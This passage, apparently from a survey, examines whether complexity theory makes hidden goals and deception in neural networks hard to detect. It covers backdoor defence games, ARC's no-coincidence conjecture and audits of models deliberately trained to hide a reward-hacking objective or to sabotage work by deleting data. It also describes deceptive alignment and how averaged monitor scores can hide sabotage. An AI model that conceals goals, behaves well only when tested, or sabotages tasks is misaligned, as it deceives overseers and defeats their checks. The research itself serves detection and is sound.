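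Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, showed that a general version of goal inference, in which a person can have several goals at once, is NP-hard. A short reduction from 3-SAT, worked out here for illustration, shows why. Suppose there are $n$ possible goals, one for each variable in the formula, and a person either has or lacks each one. For every clause, the observer sees an action that the person would take only if the clause is true. For example, the person goes to a café only if they want coffee, or want company, or do not want to save money. Some combination of goals accounts for all the observed actions exactly when the formula is satisfiable. It is therefore hard to find even one possible explanation, let alone the most probable one.

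*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) lists the five parameters that Blokpoel and colleagues examined: the number of goals, the number of values each goal can take, the number of observed actions, the number of actions available at each step, and how uncertain the best explanation is. Inference is tractable if the number of goals and the number of values per goal are both small, because an algorithm can then try every combination. Three goals with ten values each have 1,000 combinations, but thirty such goals have $10^{30}$. In the café reduction, every goal and every action has only two values, so limiting the number of values alone does not make inference tractable. Limiting the number of observed actions is not known to make it tractable either.

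Zeppi and Blokpoel use these results to test a theory that culture makes people easier to understand. They argue that sharing goals with one's neighbours is not enough, because the shared set can still be enormous. Habits and rituals might limit how many goals people pursue at once, but Zeppi and Blokpoel know of no cultural mechanism that limits the values each goal can take, and suggest looking for one.

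The theorem concerns the worst case, so inferring a goal may be easier in particular cases. In an experiment in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word the person was spelling. A model that used the visible letters to suggest a few likely words was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, and it used a fraction of the computation.

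These results apply to an observer who watches a model's actions and already knows how the model would act on each possible goal. They do not cover a researcher who reads the model's weights. The assumption about the observer's knowledge is also stronger than it may seem, because the observer cannot get that knowledge from the model's actions alone.

### Goals that behaviour cannot tell apart

Some questions have no determinate answer, even for someone with unlimited computing power, because the available evidence doesn't single one out. This is a failure of identifiability, and it arises for goals in a simple way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, a procedure that turns rewards into actions. A mouse that always turns left could be maximizing a reward $R$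 that is 1 for left and 0 for right, or minimizing $-R$. Both fit its behavior, so the behavior alone doesn't determine its reward function.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Take the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Left |
| Turn left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Left |

The first mouse maximises $R$ and the second minimises $-R$. They behave alike in every maze, because the action with the highest value of $R$ is always the one with the lowest value of $-R$. But someone who wanted to give each mouse what it prefers would send the first left and the second right. The third mouse has no preference.

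Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd pairs are hardly more complicated than the simplest pair that produces the same policy, so preferring simpler explanations does not rule them out. Suppose the planner and reward function in the simplest pair together have a description of $K$ bits. Running that planner on that reward function produces the policy, so the policy can be described in at most $K$ bits plus a constant. We get a rival pair from the policy by adding a short instruction to reward exactly what the policy does and to maximise that reward. Another short instruction flips both signs and gives a further rival. All these rivals are therefore within a constant of the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would recognise as a person's real preferences and biases is probably more complicated than the rivals. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions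 about what people want or how they err, and that these assumptions cannot come from the behaviour itself.

We have more evidence about a neural network than about a person, since we can read and change everything inside it. This evidence can distinguish between some explanations that fit the behavior equally well. If a network computes a score for each path and takes the higher one, altering the scores changes its choices, but the same alteration has no effect on a network that has only stored "turn left". An experiment can therefore distinguish the third mouse from the other two.

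The tie between the first two is different. Suppose the network's final step compares two linear scores. If we multiply both scores and the weights that read them by −1, the network still makes the same choices. We might call the scores values before the change and costs afterwards. If no other part of the network uses the scores, both labels describe the same mechanism, and no prediction about the network depends on which we choose. If another part also reads the scores, for instance to report which path is better, its reports can give us a reason to prefer one label.

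Multiplying all rewards by 10 is another relabelling, since it has the same effect in the formula for goal-directedness as multiplying $\beta$ by 10. Ng, Harada and Russell described a subtler case in 1999. Suppose a reward function adds a bonus each time the mouse enters a certain room and subtracts the same amount each time it leaves. If the mouse starts outside the room and the cheese is also outside, every complete route to the cheese has the same total reward as before, so the best route doesn't change. A network that stores the bonus still differs internally from one that doesn't, and the difference could affect the mouse's route if it looked only two steps ahead.

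Other ties exist only because nobody has run the right test. The maze network was trained with the cheese near the top right-hand corner, where "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to much the same route. Testing it in a maze with the cheese somewhere else separates the two goals. More computation or data helps with ties like this one, but no number of mazes can determine the sign of $R$.

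### Several explanations of one network

Internal evidence can be ambiguous too. A network can compute XOR with two hidden units, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$, and an output unit that adds them. We can describe the output unit as an OR gate or as an XOR gate. The two gates differ only when both of their inputs are 1, and the hidden units in this network are never both 1. If we force them both to 1, the output is 2, which matches neither gate.

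Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to check exhaustively, so computational hardness played no part in the outcome. They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates so that every gate's value followed from the gates below it. The circuits had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

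The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The paper tests two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. For each, it searches for groups of units that behave like the intermediate gates when values from other inputs are swapped in. It found 159 perfect matches, not counting redundant ones, and these included matches for both algorithms.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the ambiguity, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers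 alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The circuit counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so it counted the same circuit several times with different idle parts attached. The difference between the two algorithms matters more, because they have different intermediate steps. Whether a researcher concludes that a network computes "at least one input is 1" on its way to XOR depends on which algorithm they use to explain it.

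Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. If explanations only have to predict and control behaviour, several can be acceptable at once, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics. If only one can be correct, choosing the simplest is unlikely to be enough, since another explanation may need only one more unit. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite a published case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose ranking explanations by several virtues, including simplicity, success on new data, and how badly an explanation fails when someone modifies it.

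### Maps that can find any algorithm

The second strategy relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Its basic test is to replace an intermediate value in one run with the value from another. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are both "same" or both "different". For the pairs AA and BC, the answer is no, because the first pair is the same and the second is different. An algorithm for the task might store "the first pair is the same" as an intermediate value. If we replace this value with the one from a run that started with the pair DE, both pairs count as different and the answer changes to yes. If the network contains the same step, copying the corresponding activations from the DE run into the original run should also change the network's answer to yes.

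The relevant information is usually spread over many units, so researchers transform the activations into new coordinates, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform back. This transformation is called an alignment map. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make the swaps succeed. Most researchers allow only linear maps.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without this restriction, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions: the set of possible inputs is countable; different inputs produce different activations in every layer; every layer can produce every output; the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order; and the network solves the task.

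The middle assumptions explain why the theorem holds. If every input produces different activations in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the entire input from those activations. The map can then run the algorithm itself to compute the answer after the swap, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues confirm this. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob went to a shop. Ann gave a book to", where the right answer is Bob. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and an algorithm that stores the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time even in models that had random weights and could not do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, success with an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although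 the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Success with linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

This result affects the definition of a goal as an internal search. Under that definition, "the network searches for cheese" means that a search algorithm describes the network. If any alignment map is allowed, this is true of every network that solves the maze and meets the other assumptions, including one that uses a stored table. The definition can distinguish between these networks only if it limits which maps are allowed.

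Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map exists, because the map gives a researcher real control over the network's answers. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the system will do on new inputs and after further training. For example, if a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by judging sameness in general, the child should also solve it with arrows. Sutter and colleagues' results support this test. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the swaps mostly failed.

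Generalisation is a reasonable standard, but the result depends on which new inputs researchers choose. An explanation of a model's goal may pass on every input they think of and still fail on the one that activates a hidden behaviour. Passing also does not show where in the network a step of the computation takes place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even when a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this may not determine which part of the network represents which variable.

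Linear maps are not safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe maps that join two unrelated directions in a network's activations. Suppose the coordinate $d$ is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and the network never uses it. Another coordinate, $s$, controls the verb: "is" if $s$ is negative and "are" if it is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", $s = -1$. Now describe the same activations by the linear coordinates

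$$u = d, \qquad v = s - d.$$

For the man, $u = -1$ and $v = 0$. If we copy $u = 1$ from the sentence about the woman and leave $v$ unchanged, transforming back gives $s = v + u = 1$, and the network writes "are". The swap makes the network falsely appear to use plural verbs for women.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a feature of this kind in Pythia-1b and another in Llama 3.1 8B, where they tested the more plausible hypothesis that the model carries a one when it adds two-digit numbers. A successful swap replaces the carry in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11, so the model answers 81 instead of 91. The swaps often worked. But when the researchers deleted the two-dimensional space they had used for the swaps, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This suggests that the model barely needed the space for adding, even though changing it could control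 the answer, but the researchers caution that models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

The same caution applies to defining a goal as a representation that steers behaviour. Steering shows that altering the representation can change what the model does. To show that the model's behaviour normally depends on the representation, a researcher also needs evidence from unaltered runs or from deleting the representation.

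### What deception adds

A question about deception includes a question about a goal and adds more undefined terms. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Suppose a language model tells a journal editor that a 12-page paper has 8 pages. The model may have miscounted, or the editor may have asked for an invented example. The model deceives the editor only if it internally represents the paper as too long and writes the same text in order to mislead the editor.

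We therefore need a definition of belief. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for something inside a system to represent a fact. It must carry information about the fact, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. A linear probe that predicts the paper's length from the model's activations establishes only the first condition. The probe may also respond to something correlated with the length, such as what the model expects the editor to accept.

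To establish intent, we must compare what the model did with what it would otherwise have done. Ward and colleagues ask, in effect, whether the model would still have had a reason to act as it did if the intended result had been guaranteed. A model that writes "8 pages" to get the paper accepted has no reason to do so if acceptance is already certain. A researcher can make this comparison on a single conversation by changing the prompt, as long as the model believes what the new prompt says.

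The input to the query must also include a reader, or a model of one, because the same sentence misleads an editor who trusts it but not one who has counted the pages. The closest work in complexity theory concerns honest communication. *Intentional communication* analyses models of people who choose signals so that others can recognise their intentions, and looks for conditions that make this tractable. A theory of deception would instead need a sender who wants the receiver to reach a false conclusion.

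Replacing deception with a simpler property can give a hardness theorem. Suppose a probe is meant to score positive when the model represents a paper as too long. The query is whether there is an input on which the score is positive and the model writes that the paper is within the limit. If the model always writes this and the probe reads $h$ from the 3-SAT network, the query is NP-complete. But a yes answer shows only that the probe and the model's statement disagree on some input. That input might be a request for fiction, or the probe might be wrong.

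Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deception whose audience is the training process itself. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training so that training will not change its goal. On their account, such a model must care about what happens after the next update, understand that training is selecting it, and expect the pressure from training to end eventually. The hardness theorems discussed so far are about outputs, units, circuits and texts. They don't define any of these conditions, or belief, intent and audience more generally, so they don't show whether detecting deception is easy or hard.

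## Worst-case networks and trained networks

An NP-hardness theorem about neural networks means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm answers the query for every setting of the weights. Safety researchers only need an algorithm that works for the networks developers train, which are a tiny fraction of all possible networks. Restricting a hard problem can make it easy, but doesn't always. 3-SAT becomes easy if each clause has at most two variables, but stays NP-complete if each variable may appear at most four times. The hardness theorems don't show whether restricting the query to trained networks makes it easy.

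### Arguments about what training produces

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some networks contain planted behaviour that no efficient inspector can find. Optimists about interpretability can accept this, and can also accept that it will be just as possible to hide behaviour in future architectures. They argue that the algorithms a network learns are a special class, much less cryptographic than the set of all algorithms.

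Rice's theorem rules out a general method for verifying programs, but engineers have still verified operating-system kernels, because people wrote that code with a clear structure. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes them easier to inspect. Perhaps only a few high-level behaviours are active each time a language model writes a token, and smaller circuits affect the output only through those behaviours. An inspector could then check each token for deception with little computation. Nobody has established that networks work like this. Inspectors may also be able to watch the whole training process, whereas the hardness theorems assume that they see only the finished weights.

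The way training works gives the optimists some support. Training changes a weight only if a small change would affect the network's performance on some training example. Suppose the incoming sum of the unit $h$ in the 3-SAT network is below zero on every training example. Small changes to the weights that feed $h$ then leave it at zero, so training cannot gradually build a formula that only one input in $2^{300}$ satisfies. For the same reason, training would not remove such a unit that was already there. A hidden aim also doesn't require such an unusual trigger, because the model could respond to ordinary signs of deployment, which are rare in training and common afterwards.

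Adolfi and colleagues use worst-case analysis because researchers know little about the circuit problems they face, and because it shows which problems they can solve without further assumptions. They acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes these problems easier, such as enough redundancy for general-purpose search methods to work well. They think the mixed results of automatic circuit-finding methods are evidence against this.

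Mixed results show that current methods are unreliable, but not that the problem is hard, since a poor algorithm can fail on an easy problem. When perfect circuits are as common as they are in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, a search soon finds one, but it is only one of many possible explanations.

To make their case, the optimists would have to name a property of trained networks, give an algorithm that answers the query efficiently for every network with that property, and show that the property survives in models that have learned to hide something. The pessimists would need a hardness result for the networks that training produces, such as a proof that any algorithm that succeeds on most of these networks would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard on average. Neither side has such a result for large language models.

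The prompt can also introduce a hard problem, without anyone choosing the weights. Suppose a language model has learned to evaluate logical formulas correctly, and we give it a prompt that starts with a 3-SAT formula and leaves the assignment open. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some completion of the prompt makes the model answer "true". A query about all completions of a prompt can therefore be hard even for an ordinary trained model, at least for formulas short enough for the model to evaluate reliably. The query is hard because the model can evaluate formulas, and this doesn't make the model's goals hard to discover.

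### Satisfiability solvers as a precedent

SAT is the standard example of an NP-complete problem that computers often solve in practice. A modern solver sets one variable at a time and works out which other values this choice forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of choices that caused it, and then backtracks. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs, where the formulas can have millions of variables.

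Solvers still fail on some much smaller formulas. One well-known family encodes the claim that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes without sharing. This is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every refutation by resolution, the kind of reasoning these solvers rely on, has exponential length.

SAT solvers have made practical progress even though SAT is NP-complete, but their success may not carry over to circuit queries about trained networks. The formulas that solvers handle well mostly describe things that people designed, and formulas that describe a trained network may be less orderly. Chip designers also don't want their designs to be hard to verify, whereas training a model against a detector may favour whatever the detector misses.

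Unlike a heuristic search for circuits, a solver also gives evidence for its answers. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment, and many solvers write out a proof when no satisfying assignment exists. A solver that runs out of time reports that it has failed. A heuristic search returns a circuit without proving that no smaller one exists.

Adolfi and colleagues add that researchers often underestimate how strictly theory limits heuristics. For example, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can solve an NP-hard problem correctly on all but polynomially many inputs of each length. This theorem doesn't rule out a method that fails on only one input in a billion, because its number of errors still grows exponentially with input length. The theorem also doesn't show whether the errors would occur on trained networks.

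### Restricting the inputs

We can also keep the network as it is and consider only realistic inputs. A sufficient reason normally has to hold for every combination of values of the remaining features, including nonsensical ones. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Fixing the values of some pixels may guarantee the classification "0" for every image of these digits but not for an image that is partly a cat.

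To exclude such images, they add a second classifier $\pi$, which outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. A set of features $S$ is now a sufficient reason for the verdict on $x$ if every input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $S$ satisfies

$$\pi(z) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x).$$

This condition covers fewer inputs than before, but it can make the problem harder because an algorithm now has to analyse $\pi$ as well as $f$. Recognising a realistic image may take a neural network even where a small tree can tell a 0 from a 1. Amir and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of explanation types, the complexity of interpreting $\pi$ dominates. For example, finding a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features takes polynomial time for a decision tree, but becomes NP-hard when a neural network decides which inputs are realistic.

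A simple tree shows how this can happen. The tree outputs the value of one feature, $t$, and we want to explain its output of 0 on the all-zeros input. Without $\pi$, this is easy, because $t = 0$ is a sufficient reason and every sufficient reason includes $t$. Now let $\pi$ count an input as realistic if $t = 0$ or if the other features satisfy a given 3-SAT formula. The empty set is then a sufficient reason exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so checking it is coNP-complete.

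Restricting the inputs can also make a problem easy. If the realistic inputs are a list of $N$ recorded examples, we can check any proposed reason by running the classifier at most $N$ times. The complexity therefore depends on how we describe the realistic inputs. For questions about hidden goals, the restriction is also risky, because a description based on past data may leave out the situations in which a model would behave differently.

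### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors, or planted behaviours, as a game. Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that a defender who sees only the model may be unable to find a backdoor. In this game, the defender also sees one input and must decide whether it activates the backdoor.

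1. The attacker chooses a function $f$ from a given class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on a random input.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

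The attacker has to choose $f$ before learning the trigger. Otherwise, they could start with a backdoored function and produce $f^*$ by removing the backdoor. The original and modified functions would then look alike, so the defender could only guess which one they had.

With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, perceptrons with 99 yes-or-no features have $d = 100$.

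The defender learns a new function from random examples of the given function's behaviour and compares the two on the suspicious input. If the examples miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, the new function will probably not have the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to one in a million, the proof uses about 200,000 examples each time and limits the defender's error rate to about 0.15 per cent.

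Large neural networks need a much smaller $\varepsilon$ because their VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With a billion weights, the guarantee applies only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

The general method also takes exponential time. The defender can be efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn functions in the class from examples. But for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The same is true for ReLU networks, because they can simulate these circuits. This result assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. It also assumes the existence of indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from.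 These assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP.

Defence is very fast for decision trees of polynomial size if all inputs are equally likely. The defender runs the tree once and raises the alarm if the input passes through too many tests before it reaches a leaf. To see why this works, suppose $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on at most $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$ of inputs, and the trigger passes through $a$ tests in $f$ and $b$ tests in $f^*$. Every input that agrees with the trigger on the tested features gets different outputs from the two trees. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total, so $a + b$ is at least 60 and one of the two paths has at least 30 tests.

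The long path is unlikely to be in $f$, because the attacker chose $f$ before knowing the trigger. If $f$ has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at least 30 tests deep with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{30}$, or about one in a million. So the long path is almost always in $f^*$, and it reveals the backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the tree computes its output instead of running the tree on other inputs. Mechanistic defences can be harder to find for other classes. For Boolean formulas, one idea is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate's inputs look unusual when the backdoor is active. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that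 is almost never true.

Christiano and colleagues intend the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, with $f$ as a cooperative model and $f^*$ as one that stops cooperating on rare inputs. They note that the analogy does not hold for the random trigger, because a deceptive model need not misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. They are also wary of defences that learn a new model, since a similar learning process may have produced the deception.

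They think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce cryptographic obfuscation, but much more plausible that it would produce weights obfuscated in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the entire training process, which may reveal a trigger they could not find in the finished weights.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

One way to show that a trained network has useful structure is to prove something about it with less work than checking every input. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on small transformers that had learned to find the largest number in a list.

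Suppose each list has four numbers from 1 to 64. There are $64^4$ lists, or about 16.8 million, and running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. If a researcher discovers that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof based on this needs two tables. One lists, for every pair of numbers, how much more attention the larger one receives. The other lists how strongly copying each number favours it over every other possible output. Each table has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ entries, so the proof is about 2,000 times shorter than one that checks every list.

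The shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee because it has to assume that the smaller numbers in a list interfere with the answer as much as the tables allow. It may therefore fail to cover lists that the network gets right, and the accuracy it proves is then lower than the network's real accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. Many small errors with no apparent structure added up, which was a major obstacle.

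*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this work as a useful starting point but predicts that provable guarantees for large networks will be unworkable in the long term. ARC, which supported the project, looks for mathematical explanations that are weaker than proofs.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would look for an explanation. ARC applies the same idea to neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights, and ARC believes that some structure in the weights must explain this.

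Eric Neyman stated a precise version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which map $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits so that the output always determines the input. The surprising property, $P$, is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled all 30-bit strings at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,000 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. If a circuit still produces none, there is presumably a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

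The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checker $V$, which reads a circuit and a piece of advice, with two features:

- for every circuit with property $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes $V$ accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it doesn't have to be a proof. A circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern has property $P$ with probability about $1/e$, or 37 per cent. $V$ must accept the circuits of this kind that have $P$, and the unchanged bits may be the only structure it can use to recognize them, so it will also accept some that don't have $P$.

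Because $V$ may make such mistakes, the conjecture is much weaker than the statement NP = coNP, which most theorists believe is false. Deciding whether a circuit has property $P$ is coNP-hard. To show this, we divide the input into three blocks $x$, $y$ and $z$ of $n$ bits each, and build a circuit that flips all of $z$ if $x$ makes a given formula false and otherwise leaves the input unchanged. An input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros exactly when $x$ satisfies the formula, so the circuit has property $P$ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If $V$ never accepted a circuit without the property, its advice would provide short proofs for a coNP-hard problem, and NP would equal coNP.

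The conjecture concerns only whether explanations exist. It could be true even if nobody could find the advice efficiently, and ARC doesn't expect people to be able to understand such explanations. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in this sense and change its research direction.

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023. According to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time when it published the post. In March 2025, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Neyman reports experiments with small reversible circuits in which the reason for property $P$ was obvious from the circuit. This evidence is encouraging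 but limited, because small circuits have little room for complicated reasons.

The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that, if true, it doesn't follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A future version of the conjecture might use random neural networks instead of reversible circuits, since wide networks with certain activation functions, such as tanh, have nearly independent outputs. In June 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still treated the no-coincidence principle as central, but acknowledged that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it in an estimate.

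### Explaining a network while it trains

*Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a more concrete aim that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted, which is to estimate, more accurately than random sampling can, how often a model does something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If researchers can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they need only about three million samples to estimate the probability of a catastrophe as $10^{-18}$. Without knowing this, they would need about $10^{18}$ samples.

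ARC's matching sampling principle states that methods based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling. In simplified form, every network $M$ has a short explanation that allows an estimator to produce an estimate $G$ of the network's average output with

$$(G - \mathbb{E}[M])^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}[M],$$

in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over that many random inputs. The full version asks for good estimates on randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

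The estimator may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network with $n$-bit inputs outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, but its known structure suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but ARC's estimator should return $100/2^n$ until it receives an explanation for the pattern. This rule is meant to guard against a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it.

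*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that, for wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights, ARC's method estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does, in theory and in practice, without running the network. The method works through the layers in order, using the means, variances and higher-order correlations of one layer to estimate those of the next. Hilton compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step is to handle what training adds to the random weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

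Worst-case hardness is one reason the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to follow training from the start. ARC acknowledges that analysing a finished model would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated its weights. It plans to run an explaining algorithm alongside training and record each new structure as it appears. ARC hopes that this would take about as much computation as the training itself.

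According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a comparable ambition, fully understanding networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate misbehaviour in current models.

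In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes ARC's programme as two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The other is that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

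Complexity theory bears on both of ARC's bets. If NP ≠ coNP, some true statements about circuits have no short proofs, so ARC's explanations have to be weaker than proofs. The NP-hardness theorems make it unlikely that an efficient algorithm can find the best explanation of an arbitrary network from its final weights alone. They don't rule out the second bet, because an algorithm with access to the training process has more information than the weights contain and only has to explain networks that training can produce.

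## Searching for hidden goals and deception in real models

Researchers have also tested whether they can find hidden goals in trained language models. They usually plant the goal themselves, because otherwise they couldn't check whether an answer was right. This also avoids the problem of defining a goal, since the right answer is whatever the training was designed to instil.

The experiments answer different queries. Some check a property on a given list of inputs, such as whether a model sabotages its task in any of 2,000 conversations. Others search among a model's parts or among possible descriptions of its goal. Developers also want to know that no input will lead a model to pursue a dangerous goal, but none of the experiments establishes that.

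### Audits of planted goals

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that score a language model's replies during training. The model first read documents describing 52 supposed flaws of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. It also began to exploit flaws that the further training had left out, which suggests it had learned the general objective.

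Three of the four teams found the objective, a result that *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) builds on. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. They searched the training data, looked for prompts that made the model reveal its objective, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's activations down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label the features afterwards.

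The teams searched among possible descriptions of the goal and needed only one correct description to win. They didn't have to show that the model had no other goal. The training data also made the task easier because it included documents describing the flaws in plain English, and nobody writes such documents about a goal that a model picks up by accident.

Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave the same challenge to an AI investigator. In one run, the investigator used interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a single investigation identified the root cause 10 to 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings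 of several raised this to 42 per cent.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to classify the five models.

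The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the harmless models. The automated agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had detected clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid this evidence. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

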